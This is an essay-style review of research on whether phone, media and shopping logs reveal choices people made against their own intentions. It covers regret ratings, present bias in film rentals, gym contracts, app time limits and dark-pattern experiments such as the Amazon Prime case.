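Experience sampling records behavior closer to when it happens, by having a device interrupt people during the day with a short question. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an influential study in which Hofmann and colleagues collected 7,827 reports of desires from 205 adults. Desires to use media were among the most frequent. They conflicted with other goals more often than most desires did, and people resisted them less successfully than many other urges. But a conflict doesn't necessarily mean that someone acted against their intentions. A person who wants to watch a show and also needs to do the laundry has a conflict whichever they choose, and may sensibly choose the show.

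In *To Stop or Not to Stop*, Zheng and Choe (2026) compared the judgments of 37 Android users who wanted to cut down on excessive phone use with what they did next. For at least two weeks, an app interrupted some of their phone sessions and asked them to rate what they should do now, from 1 (stop) to 10 (continue). It then logged how long they continued. The question asks what people should do in the moment, so it is closer to a test for akrasia than to a check on an earlier plan.

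Across 5,772 answers, the correlation between the rating and the remaining time was 0.07. Zheng and Choe also split the answers at a rating of 5.5 and at five more minutes of use. The following table is based on their percentages.

| | Stopped within 5 minutes | Went on for longer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned toward stopping | 13.4% | 14.9% | 28.3% |
| Leaned toward continuing | 35.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
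| Total | 48.6% | 51.4% | 100% |

When participants leaned toward stopping, they went on for more than five minutes 53% of the time, compared with 51% when they leaned toward continuing. It would be almost impossible to tell from session lengths alone which way they had leaned.

Participants who felt strongly that they should stop did tend to stop sooner (the correlation was 0.30 among ratings from 1 to 5). At the other end of the scale, "continue" often meant finishing a task. One participant who wanted to continue finished her task in a minute and a half and put the phone down satisfied. The 14.9% is also too high as an estimate for phone use in general, because the sessions with a question lasted a median of eight minutes, compared with under two minutes for all sessions, and because Zheng and Choe excluded five people who almost always answered "continue".

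For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues had 17 Android users spend a week picking their purpose from a list when they opened an app. The options included communicating, getting information and having no specific goal. Software then took a screenshot every five seconds. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 34,313 screenshots from social media apps by activity, and its labels matched those of human coders about 79% of the time.

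In sessions people opened to communicate, only 37% of screenshots showed them communicating. Ahmed and colleagues later cited this as drift in about 60% of sessions, but the figure is a share of screenshots and covers only sessions opened to communicate. Of 136 such sessions, 90 contained something other than messaging. Even that count probably overstates lapses, because the other screenshots included ads, notifications and blank screens, and someone who replies to a friend and then looks at the friend's holiday photos hasn't obviously broken a plan.

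People may also lose their purpose while using an app. In *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018) logged 86,402 app sessions by 45 American adults and asked about motivation in 9,318 of them, at the start, partway through or at the end. People were less likely to report a specific purpose when asked later in a session, particularly when browsing social media or looking for entertainment. The researchers asked at most once per session because they expected the interruption to change what people did next, so the decline comes from comparing different sessions. If people with a clear purpose finish quickly, aimless sessions will be overrepresented among the later answers, even if nobody's purpose fades.

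### The number missing from the log

A log contains the time someone spent on an app. Whether they stayed too long depends on how long they meant to stay:

overshoot = time spent − time intended

A half-hour session overshoots by 25 minutes if the person meant to stay for five, and by nothing if they meant to stay for thirty. The log entry is the same in both cases. If someone always plans to stay for five minutes, subtracting five from the session length gives the exact overshoot. The more that person's plans vary, the less accurately session length predicts the overshoot.

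Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, over a week. Each time participants closed a social media app, they reported how much they regretted the session and whether they had spent less or more time on it than they intended. Across 1,445 sessions, regret correlated at 0.48 with the gap between actual and intended time (about 23% of the variation) and at 0.20 with the session's actual length (about 4%). When a statistical model included both, the coefficient for length halved from 0.36 to 0.18, while the coefficient for the gap fell only from 0.76 to 0.72.

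The comparison somewhat favors the gap between planned and actual use over session length. Participants reported the gap after the session, in the same survey as their regret, and a person who is annoyed about a session may misremember having planned a shorter one. The phone measured session length, so this memory error couldn't strengthen the link between length and regret.

Guo and colleagues' design largely avoids the problem, since their participants stated their intentions when they opened the app and rated their regret in the evening. Participants most regretted sessions with no specific goal, followed by those they had opened to browse social media, and least regretted sessions for getting things done. Intention still predicted regret after Guo and colleagues accounted for the app, the activity and the time spent. Session length also helped predict regret, although it is a poor guide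 to it.

The time of day matters in a similar way. Zheng and Choe's participants were more inclined at night than in the morning to say that they should stop, but how much longer they stayed did not clearly differ after adjusting for the app in use and several other factors. Ahmed and colleagues found that people regretted late-night sessions more than daytime ones of the same length, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. A session at 1 a.m. takes time from sleep, which the session's length doesn't show. The log contains the time, so a platform could use it as a clue, although it would misjudge people who work nights.

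Platforms also record which part of an app someone is using. For *Reflect, not Regret* (2021), Cho, Choi and colleagues had 29 young adults in South Korea mark the parts of each session they regretted. Some regretted checking a feed of people they followed after they had run out of new posts. Others regretted getting sidetracked by suggested posts beside the search box when they had gone to search for something, or watching short videos for "just a bit more". Guo and colleagues' participants likewise regretted recommended posts more than posts from accounts they followed. These are averages, though, so a platform that demoted every recommended video would also demote the ones people were glad to find.

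Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict regret before a session began, using phone records and a cheap smartwatch. They counted a session as regretted if its regret rating was above that person's median. Their model ranked a regretted session above another session about 74% of the time (an AUC of 0.740) when it had earlier data from the same person, but only 55.5% of the time for new people, which is not much better than guessing. Phone records alone reached 73.2% for known users, so the watch added almost nothing on average.

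The 74% may be too high. The model's inputs included the previous day's screen time, the previous day's step count and the day of the week, which are the same for every session on a given day. Ahmed and colleagues split each person's sessions at random, so the model could train on some of a Tuesday's sessions and be tested on others. It may have learned which particular days were bad, which would help little in predicting sessions on new days. However, a platform might do better than this model, because it would have plenty of information from the session itself, and the model had none.

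In Zheng and Choe's study, a model trained only on other people's data explained 25% of the variation in how much longer a new user would stay, but its predictions of whether that user thought they should stop were worse than guessing the other participants' average answer. A model trained on at least a week of the user's own answers explained 24% of the variation in these judgments. A platform would therefore probably have to collect answers from each user for a while before it could predict them.

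### Regret as a training label

A company could collect regret ratings and train a model to predict them, as it now does with clicks. A ranking formula like LinkedIn's could then count the predicted chance of regret against a post. This would help only if the ratings distinguish what people did against their intentions from what they meant to do.

Regret ratings are an imperfect measure of whether people departed from their intentions. In Guo and colleagues' data, people who opened an app to communicate and did nothing else rated their regret at 2.87 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. When they drifted into other activities, the average was 3.02, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Sessions opened to browse social media averaged 3.95, so people regretted browsing as planned more than they regretted drifting from a plan to communicate. A model trained on these ratings would learn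 that browsing is worse than messaging, but very little about which sessions had departed from the plan.

This may not be a defect, because a lapse can go against a person's considered judgment as well as an intention, and people can judge that a plan was bad. Guo and colleagues suggest that participants who had sent the message they came to send were satisfied overall, whatever they did next. If so, the ratings are better evidence of which sessions people value than of which ones they planned.

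Hindsight also affects reports of regret. Watching clips for twenty minutes at midnight may seem harmless at the time but stupid the next morning if the baby woke at four. Cho and colleagues asked about regret immediately after use. Guo and colleagues waited until 8 p.m. and showed people their own screenshots, because they thought that comparing a session with the alternatives takes reflection. Ahmed and colleagues asked as soon as the app closed and discarded answers that came more than an hour late. Within that hour, people who answered later reported about as much regret as those who answered sooner, but an hour is too short to show how they would feel after a bad night.

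People may also have learned from others what they ought to regret. In Guo and colleagues' results, people regretted aimless use most and getting things done least. This order matches conventional disapproval, and it would look the same whether people were applying their own standards or repeating someone else's. Some details suggest that learned guilt isn't the whole explanation. One participant was less likely to regret using Facebook as a deliberate break than as a way to put off a task, and people distinguished between kinds of posts within the same app. General disapproval of social media would not obviously produce these distinctions. Still, Cho and colleagues call regret an imperfect metric, and a study can easily select for guilt by recruiting only people who want to use their phones less, as Zheng and Choe did.

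Self-blame also complicates the ratings. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts in a Reddit forum about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, sorts people's anger over digital distraction into anger at the disorder and disappointment in themselves. It also has a category for failed attempts to restrict access. Psychologists often define regret as involving self-blame, so a person who blames the disorder for a lost evening might report less regret than one who blames a lack of willpower, even if both had tried to stop. We can't estimate how common either reaction is from forum posts.

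The studies that measure regret for individual sessions are all small, with 17, 21 and 29 participants, and one person supplied 17% of Ahmed and colleagues' sessions. Thousands of sessions from a few dozen people show how those people vary from day to day much better than they show how other people do. About 80% of the variation in Ahmed and colleagues' regret ratings came from differences between sessions by the same person, so a platform that labeled some users as regretful and others as content would miss most of the variation.

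Collecting many more ratings would also cause problems. Zheng and Choe's participants dismissed 591 questions and let another 1,017 expire, and people absorbed in a video may be especially likely to ignore them. Asking can also change the behavior. Several participants said the questions made them think about their phone use. Conner and Norman describe an experiment in which asking people whether they would regret not exercising made their intentions a better predictor of their visits to a sports center.

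People can regret something and still choose it again. One of Zheng and Choe's participants had bad insomnia and tried leaving his phone in another room or on another floor. This usually made him more anxious about sleeping, so he went back to using the phone in bed. He knew this wasn't ideal, but said it was "good enough for now". If he rates a midnight session as one he should stop and then carries on, his data will look the same as that of someone who has lost control. Asking whether he would do the same tomorrow night could distinguish the two cases. A model trained only on the first answer would learn to get him off the phone, even though he had already tried that and gone back.

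## Studies of the same people choosing at different times and costs

Some logs record two choices by the same person about the same thing, one made in advance and one made on the spot. Researchers can compare these choices to look for conflicts between plans and behavior. They don't have to ask people what they regret, so faulty memory and learned guilt can't distort the data.

### Films chosen for later

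In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) analyzed four months of rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by mail. Customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep three films at home for as long as they liked. They ranked the films they wanted in an online queue, and whenever they returned one, Quickflix sent the next available film. The queue recorded which films customers chose to watch later, and the return dates roughly indicated when they felt like watching them.

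Milkman and colleagues expected people to choose worthier films for later than for tonight. They called a film a "should" film if it mainly offered long-term benefits and a "want" film if it mainly offered immediate pleasure. They paid 145 Americans to rate films from 1 to 7 on each quality, then scored each film by subtracting its "want" rating from its "should" rating. Only 500 of the rated films were in the Quickflix catalog, so they used those films' ratings to build a formula that predicted the score from details such as genre and age. They then applied the formula, which explained 44% of the variation in the ratings, to all 17,258 titles. The highest score went to *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, and the lowest to *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

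Customers kept films for 12 days on average. A given customer kept a film about 2% longer for each additional standard deviation in its score. At that rate, a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* a day and a half longer than the action film *Alien vs. Predator*.

The order in which customers returned films is more direct evidence of a conflict. Milkman and colleagues found 11,964 cases in which a customer had ranked one film above another and received the second before returning the first. Customers returned the lower-ranked film first 13.3% of the time when the higher-ranked film was the worthier of the two, compared with 11.3% when it was the less worthy.

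This difference fits present bias, but most of the reversals must have had other causes. Customers reversed the order in about 800 of the 6,019 pairs with the worthier film ranked first. At the 11.3% rate, they would have reversed about 680 anyway, and the log does not show which reversals were the additional 120. A recommender that treated every reversal as a lapse would usually be wrong. Milkman and colleagues point out that the true effect may be larger, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and so could not reverse the order.

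It is also hard to tell which customers were biased. Among the 3,915 who rented enough films for an individual estimate, 55% held "should" films longer and 45% returned them sooner. Each estimate used about 26 rentals, so chance could have put many customers in the wrong group.

Someone might also have a good reason to keep a documentary for weeks, such as waiting for the rare evening when they are in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that the delay shrank with experience. A one-standard-deviation rise in a film's score added about 2.1% to the holding time for customers with an average number of past rentals, but about 1.3% for those with one standard deviation more rental experience. Customers who were sensibly waiting for the right mood would have had no reason to change. Experienced customers didn't switch to lighter films either, so they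 seem to have become better at watching the worthy ones.

That answer is reasonable but not decisive. Customers could also have learned how often the right mood comes along, and the order of their returns showed no statistically significant learning. In a separate survey, 121 people explained why they had once returned films in the wrong order. About 65% said the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, and 31% said they were saving the other one for the right mood. Even the first answer confirms only that their preference changed, not that the evening choice was a mistake.

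### Groceries and gym contracts

Online grocery orders allow a similar comparison, because customers choose how far ahead to order. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, studied more than a million orders placed with a North American grocer in 2005. Among orders completed two to five days before delivery, the share of the same customer's spending that went to fresh food rose by 0.24 percentage points with each extra day, or about 37 cents on an average order of $155. The share spent on the ten most "want"-like categories fell by 0.06 points with each extra day.

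Orders for the next day broke the pattern, with about the same mix as orders placed two days ahead. In a follow-up survey of 230 people, those who imagined ordering for tomorrow thought more about specific meals, and they tended to choose healthier food for those meals. Customers also chose when to order, so a calm week might lead someone both to plan ahead and to eat better. Milkman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with their grocery data. The effects are so small that the timing of an order gives almost no indication of whether a particular tub of ice cream was a lapse.

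Gym members spent more on what they planned to do. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass cost $100. Four out of five would have paid less for the same number of visits by using the passes.

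A member might buy such a contract as a commitment device. Someone who expects to be tempted to stay home could reasonably pay in advance so that each visit is free. Or the member may expect to go more often than they will. DellaVigna and Malmendier prefer the second explanation. They asked 48 people in a shopping mall to forecast their own gym attendance for the next month, and the average forecast was 9.5 visits. The members in the data averaged 4.17. The comparison is loose because the forecasters and the members were different people. But members also waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit before canceling, at a cost of $187, and a wish to make each visit free can't explain paying for months without visits.

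An analyst who saw only the contracts would have concluded that these members exercised at least twice a week. Relying only on records of advance choices can therefore be as misleading as relying only on records of impulsive ones.

### What a saved item adds to a click

A play or a click records a choice made when the content was one tap away. A queue, a bookmark or an advance order records an earlier choice and its date. With both records, a platform can find the items that people plan to watch but keep putting off. It can also separate people who delete a saved item, and have probably changed their minds, from people who leave it saved and watch something else.

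Two users might each watch seven clips and three documentaries, although one of them had meant to watch documentaries on seven evenings. If that user had saved a documentary on each of those evenings and the other had saved none, a record that included saves would help tell them apart.

The value of the extra record depends partly on what the person gave up to make the choice. A film from the Quickflix queue took up one of three places, so ordering a documentary meant having one fewer action film at home. Bookmarking usually involves no such tradeoff, and people can save a long article because they like the idea of having read it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also implies that a platform that finds a conflict between the saved item and the played one still needs a reason to favor either.

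### Paying people to use their phones less

In the film, grocery and gym studies, people decided for themselves when to choose and what to pay. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song varied both in a randomized experiment. They used ads on Facebook and Instagram to recruit about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

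For three weeks, a random quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of these apps, up to $150. They learned about the offer three weeks before it began. Separately, a random 60% could use Phone Dashboard to set a daily time limit for each app, but received no money for doing so. A new limit took effect only the next day, so participants set it before they faced the temptation. When time ran out, the app closed, and most participants who wanted more time had to wait before they could go back.

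| | Change in daily use compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Payment, three weeks before it began | −5 minutes |
| Payment, while it lasted | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Payment, first three weeks afterward | −19 minutes |
| Payment, next three weeks | −12 minutes |
| Limits, average over 12 weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

Lapses can't be identified from the payment alone, because a person who gives up an hour of videos for $2.50 may have enjoyed them and valued them at less than $2.50. But the reduction that remained after the money stopped is evidence of habit, in the economists' broad sense that using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow.

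The limits are better evidence of lapses, because they changed only what people could do later and added no reward. About 89% of those who could set limits chose ones that would have cut into their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Participants restricted Facebook most. Differences between apps give a platform some idea of where people expect to overdo it, but they don't show which posts are involved, because each limit covers a whole app.

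People offered the payment correctly predicted that they would still be using the apps less after it ended. Cutting down before the paid weeks would have made those weeks easier, but they hardly did so. Someone who inferred their beliefs from their behavior would have wrongly concluded that they didn't expect habits to form.

### How the model reaches 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the app use they measured. They define a self-control problem as using an app more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance, so they treat the advance choice as the standard. They measured a smaller effect in their experiment and account for the difference with a model of habit.

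During the paid weeks, each hour on the apps effectively cost $2.50, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. If use falls linearly with price, each extra dollar per hour reduces it by about 22 minutes a day.

The model treats temptation as a discount on using the apps, and it assumes that the limits removed all temptation and had no other effect. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. Charging $1.09 an hour would have produced the same reduction. Under these assumptions, people in the moment behave as if an hour on the apps were worth $1.09 more than they thought in advance.

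The model then adds habit, as a stock that past use builds up and that partly fades every three weeks:

new stock = ρ × (old stock + use)

Each unit of stock raises use by an amount λ. Allcott and colleagues estimate ρ and λ from how the effect of the payment faded. The effect first fell from 56 minutes to 19, about a third of its original size. If the stock disappeared completely after one period, the effect would next fall to a third of 19, or about 6 minutes. It actually fell to 12, so some of the older stock must have survived. The estimates that fit are ρ = 0.30 and λ = 1.15.

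Someone who uses the apps steadily builds up a stock equal to ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.43, times their use. Multiplying by 1.15 gives 0.49, so about half of each person's steady use depends on the habit that the use itself created. If the limits remove 24.3 minutes, the weaker habit should eventually remove about 12 more, then another 6, and so on:

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Dividing 48 by the original 153 minutes gives 31%. The dollar amounts cancel out, so the estimate doesn't depend on valuing temptation at $1.09. It depends mainly on the effect of the limits and how slowly the effect of the payment faded.

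The assumption about limits could be wrong in either direction. Many participants could extend their time after a delay, so some temptation probably remained, which would make the estimate too low. But a limit set yesterday can stop someone who has a good reason to stay longer today, and the model counts those minutes as a self-control problem. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

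The assumption about habit is more doubtful. It accounts for about half of the 48 minutes, which the experiment didn't measure directly. If habits weakened as the model predicts, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. If habits don't respond to limits, the 24 minutes measured directly, about 16% of use, would be the better estimate.

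Most of the alternative calculations gave figures higher than 31%, as did adjusting the sample to look more like the US population. All of these calculations use data from one experiment, which was run early in the pandemic and measured only volunteers' phone use. Roughly half of the time that the limits freed up went to other phone apps.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still attribute about a third of social media use to self-control problems in their policy brief *Digital addiction*. They stress that people differ widely. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also caution that short videos have become far more popular since the experiment, and that the participants were adults with an average age of 34.

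The brief also distinguishes addictive features, which people use but would choose in advance not to have, from features that are merely engaging. Both increase the time people spend, so researchers can't tell them apart from a log of minutes. An experiment could distinguish them by giving some people a new feature and measuring the limits they set for the following week. If they set tighter limits, the feature has probably made their self-control problem worse, whereas looser limits probably mean they like it. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this distinction.

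### A pause before an app opens

A much shorter delay can help identify habits. One Sec is a phone app for people who want to stop opening other apps so often without thinking. When a user taps an app they have chosen to limit, One Sec shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds and lets them back out. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen collected data from 280 users over six weeks for *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. Riedel created the app, so the study was not independent.

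Users backed out after 36% of their attempts. Over the six weeks, the number of times they actually opened the chosen apps fell by 57%, according to Refinery29's *Will The ‘One Sec’ App Help Kill My Social Media Addiction?*. If 36% of attempts end at the pause, attempts must also have fallen by about a third to account for the rest of that drop.

The pause gives users a moment to decide whether to open an app they might otherwise open out of habit. Suppose someone picks up their phone in an elevator and taps Instagram. If a few seconds and an exit button are enough to make them put the phone away, they probably had no strong reason to open the app. Without the pause, the log would contain a visit and perhaps several minutes of scrolling instead of an abandoned attempt.

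People may abandon an attempt they meant to make because the wait puts them off. Someone who only wanted to check the time of a party may decide that the answer isn't worth several seconds and a few extra taps. The drop in attempts is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that the habit had weakened or that people had learned to avoid an annoying screen.

A longer study of the app, by Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), found that users tried to open the chosen apps less often over time but continued past the pause in a larger share of cases. They interpret this as more intentional use, because the idle attempts had disappeared and the deliberate ones remained. But users might also learn to tap through the pause automatically. A platform could check by occasionally moving the buttons. If users then slow down or make mistakes, they had probably been tapping out of habit.

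The length of the delay matters for temptation as well as habit. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants who reached a limit could extend it immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. According to the 2026 brief, a person who asks for more time that will start in five minutes is choosing for the near future, when the temptation to use the app may already have faded. If so, the request is closer to what they would have chosen in advance. Comparing the versions could show how quickly temptation fades, but Allcott and colleagues have not yet published that analysis.

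### Whether advance choices deserve more trust

When people choose in advance, they may be expressing who they would like to be. Someone may fill a queue with documentaries because they like to think of themselves as a person who watches them. If a recommender took that queue as the user's true preference, it would recommend documentaries that bore them.

Quickflix customers kept ordering the kinds of films they had repeatedly failed to get around to, and with experience they watched them sooner. If they had only wanted to look serious, experience should have taught them to stop ordering such films. Similarly, most people in the phone experiment kept their limits long after the surveys stopped mentioning the limits, and only about 4% used the option to turn the feature off for good.

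People can also keep an arrangement out of inertia, as the gym members did when they went on paying after they had stopped going. But keeping a limit is better evidence of what someone wants than keeping a subscription. A gym fee is charged without any reminder, while a limit interrupts its owner whenever it takes effect, which gives anyone annoyed by it a new reason to remove it.

Advance choices may also rest on bad forecasts, but this problem is easier to fix. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked their 48 respondents to suppose that they would go to the gym five times a month, 30 preferred the ten-visit pass to the monthly contract. Before asking users whether to recommend more documentaries, a video service could likewise tell them how many of their last twenty saved ones they had finished. Such information may not remove the error completely. Allcott and colleagues reminded participants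 of their recent use before asking for predictions, and the control group still underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. That error was much smaller than the one in the gym forecasts, which were more than double the actual attendance.

A more technical objection is that demand for commitment devices may not be good evidence that people know they have a self-control problem, though economists often treat it that way. In an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 participants, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022, *Who Chooses Commitment?*) offered contracts that penalized people for failing to go and paid nothing for success. Many people accepted and exercised more as a result, but they were barely more likely than the others to have a self-control problem or to believe they had one.

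Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand for these contracts to noise and incorrect beliefs. Such a contract can only cost money, so a person without a self-control problem should refuse it. But if people are unsure what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them, some will overestimate its value and accept, which will look like a demand for commitment. In another part of the experiment, Carrera and colleagues made people more aware of their own inconsistency, and fewer of them wanted a contract. More should have wanted one if this awareness were the source of the demand. Brodeur reran the analysis in 2024 and confirmed the main results.

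People can also choose a commitment that harms them. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which low-income clients designed their own savings plans and set their own penalties for missing payments. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money.

Allcott and colleagues argue that noise is a smaller problem in their experiment than in the one by Carrera and colleagues. Their participants set and kept limits over 12 weeks, while Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. They add that people who used the limits more tended to report more addictive behavior and a stronger wish to cut down, which random errors would not produce.

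The third reason comes from asking people how much they value being paid to change, a method that Carrera and colleagues themselves favor. Someone who expects to earn $40 by using their phone less, but would turn down $45 in cash to get the offer, must value the incentive itself. About a quarter of participants said they had wanted the incentive even though it might leave them with less money. Estimates based on these valuations imply larger self-control problems than the limits do.

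These replies work well for the group average. They are less reassuring for a platform that wants to treat each user's limit as evidence about that user, because with a moderate correlation it would be wrong about many individuals. Watching what happens to the limit would help, but someone who deletes it may have solved the problem, changed their mind or given up. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency for people to stop using such tools.

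The absence of a limit is even weaker evidence of what people meant to do. Only 5% of people who signed up for the phone experiment already used an app to restrict their phone use, yet most participants who were given the limit feature used it. People may not know that such tools exist, may find them too easy to evade, or may wrongly expect to stop in time without one.

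## Experiments on interfaces that mislead people into clicking

People in the phone experiments chose to let an app slow them down, but companies can also slow people down for their own purposes, using dark patterns such as a "decline" button hidden two screens after "accept". The log then records "accepted" whether a person wanted the product, misread the page or gave up looking for the "decline" button. A model trained on this log learns that the product is popular, even though some people accepted only because the "decline" button was hidden.

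### Five designs and the traces they leave

| Design | How it works | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost | A fee appears only on the last page or in small print | Many people leave at the last step or ask for their money back |
| Obstructed cancellation | Leaving takes far more steps than joining | People start to cancel, stop partway and keep paying |
| Preselected option | The box is already ticked | People accept without touching the box, and far fewer accept when it starts empty |
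| Confusing wording | "No" means yes, or both answers sound like a refusal | People reverse their answer soon afterward |
| Repeated prompting | The same request returns until the person agrees | A single "yes" follows a series of refusals |

These traces have innocent explanations too. Someone may refuse notifications seven times and agree on the eighth because a parcel is on its way. Many logs also omit the traces. If a company stores only each user's current setting, a person who gave in on the eighth request looks the same as one who agreed immediately.

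In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) measured how common such designs are on shopping sites. Their program visited about 11,000 popular sites, put products in the cart and went to the checkout. It grouped similar text from about 53,000 product pages, and the researchers inspected the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the total, and the more popular sites were more likely to have them. The true share must be higher, because the program read only text and missed tricks that depend on color or layout. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, so the same misleading design can distort the logs of many shops in the same direction.

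*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer agencies abroad, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps examined. The review looked at companies selling subscriptions, so its figure doesn't show that dark patterns have become more common.

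### An identity-theft plan nobody asked for

Companies often test different versions of their pages but rarely publish the results. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran what they describe as the first public test of how well dark patterns work. They recruited just under 2,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the US population. After answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy, participants were told that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan that would later cost them money. Luguri and Strahilevitz randomly varied what people had to do to get out of it.

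The control group could accept or decline on one screen. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people who went on to decline had to pick a reason from a list. The aggressive version added several screens about identity theft, with a timer that kept people from skipping ahead. It then asked whether they were sure they wanted to decline, with the options "Yes" and "No, cancel".

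| Version | Stayed enrolled |
|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% |
| Mild | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% |

The plan's price, $2.99 or $8.99 a month, made no clear difference to how many people stayed enrolled, which suggests that many of them hadn't weighed it. In a second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the designs separately. Putting the cost in small print, asking a confusing question and adding extra steps worked best.

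Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones. A model trained on such data could predict that less educated people particularly want identity-theft protection, and a company that used those predictions to target ads would show them the same page again.

The aggressive version made many participants angry, but the mild one more than doubled enrollment without doing so. A company that relies on complaints to find misleading pages would therefore probably catch only the aggressive version.

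The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* explains that participants believed their money was at stake, but nobody paid. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how many people would have canceled or used the plan. People may also click through a survey more carelessly than they would spend money in a shop.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) tested dark patterns during ordinary browsing. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the cookie requests they saw. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while purely visual changes had smaller effects. But people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern. Some may have been happy to share their data and others may have clicked "accept" automatically, so even on a neutral page, acceptance doesn't prove that someone meant to share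 their data.

### From 10 to 25 percent

Suppose a video service randomly shows each visitor one of two sign-up pages. On the plain page, 100 of 1,000 visitors sign up. On the other page, which hides the "no thanks" link, 250 of 1,000 do. Because chance decided who saw which page, about 100 people in the second group would have signed up on the plain page too. If the hidden link put none of them off, it produced the other 150 sign-ups:

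share of sign-ups produced by the design = (25 − 10)/25 = 60%

The share of sign-ups produced by the design is higher if the design also drove some willing customers away. If 40 of the 100 people who would have joined on the plain page left in annoyance, only 60 of the 250 subscribers would have joined anyway, and the design produced the other 190, or 76%. Apart from sampling error, 60% is therefore a minimum. The same calculation for Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment gives at least 56% of enrollments in the mild version and 73% in the aggressive one.

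The service can't identify the 150 people from its log, because each person saw only one page. All 250 entries record that the person subscribed, but not what they would have done on the plain page. Deleting all 250 from the training data would remove up to 100 people who would have joined anyway, while keeping them all would leave in at least 150 who subscribed because of the design.

Dividing visitors into groups helps a little. Suppose half of the visitors to each page are new, and 10% of both new and returning visitors join on the plain page. On the misleading page, 180 of 500 new visitors join, compared with 70 of 500 returning ones. The misleading design then produced at least 72% of the new visitors' sign-ups and 29% of the returning visitors'. The service can now make a better guess about each subscriber, but still only from the behavior of a group.

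A group estimate is enough for some purposes, such as ranking plans by how many people want them. Suppose the service also sells a music plan, and 15% of visitors buy it on a plain page. Across the plain and misleading versions of the video page, 350 of 2,000 visitors signed up, so a model trained on a log that doesn't record the page version would rank the video plan first, 17.5% to 15%. If the log does record it, the model can predict sign-ups on the plain page and rank the music plan first, 15% to 10%. Deciding whether to recommend more videos to a particular subscriber is harder, because that depends on whether this person wanted the plan.

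A sign-up caused by the design may still be intentional. A more prominent offer can attract people who would otherwise have overlooked it and are glad to have found it. An analyst needs some evidence of what the person understood or wanted before calling a sign-up a mistake.

### Amazon Prime

In 2023, the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for free shipping and other services, alleging that the company had deceived tens of millions of people into enrolling and then made it difficult to leave. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that the cancellation process had many steps and was known as "Iliad". An Amazon employee described unwanted enrollments as "an unspoken cancer" in internal records cited in the case.

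The judge ruled partly in the FTC's favor on September 17, 2025, finding that Amazon had taken customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. A jury trial began five days later, and the two sides settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, explain the price and automatic renewal before people enroll, and make canceling as simple as joining. TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* reports that Amazon had to remove a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

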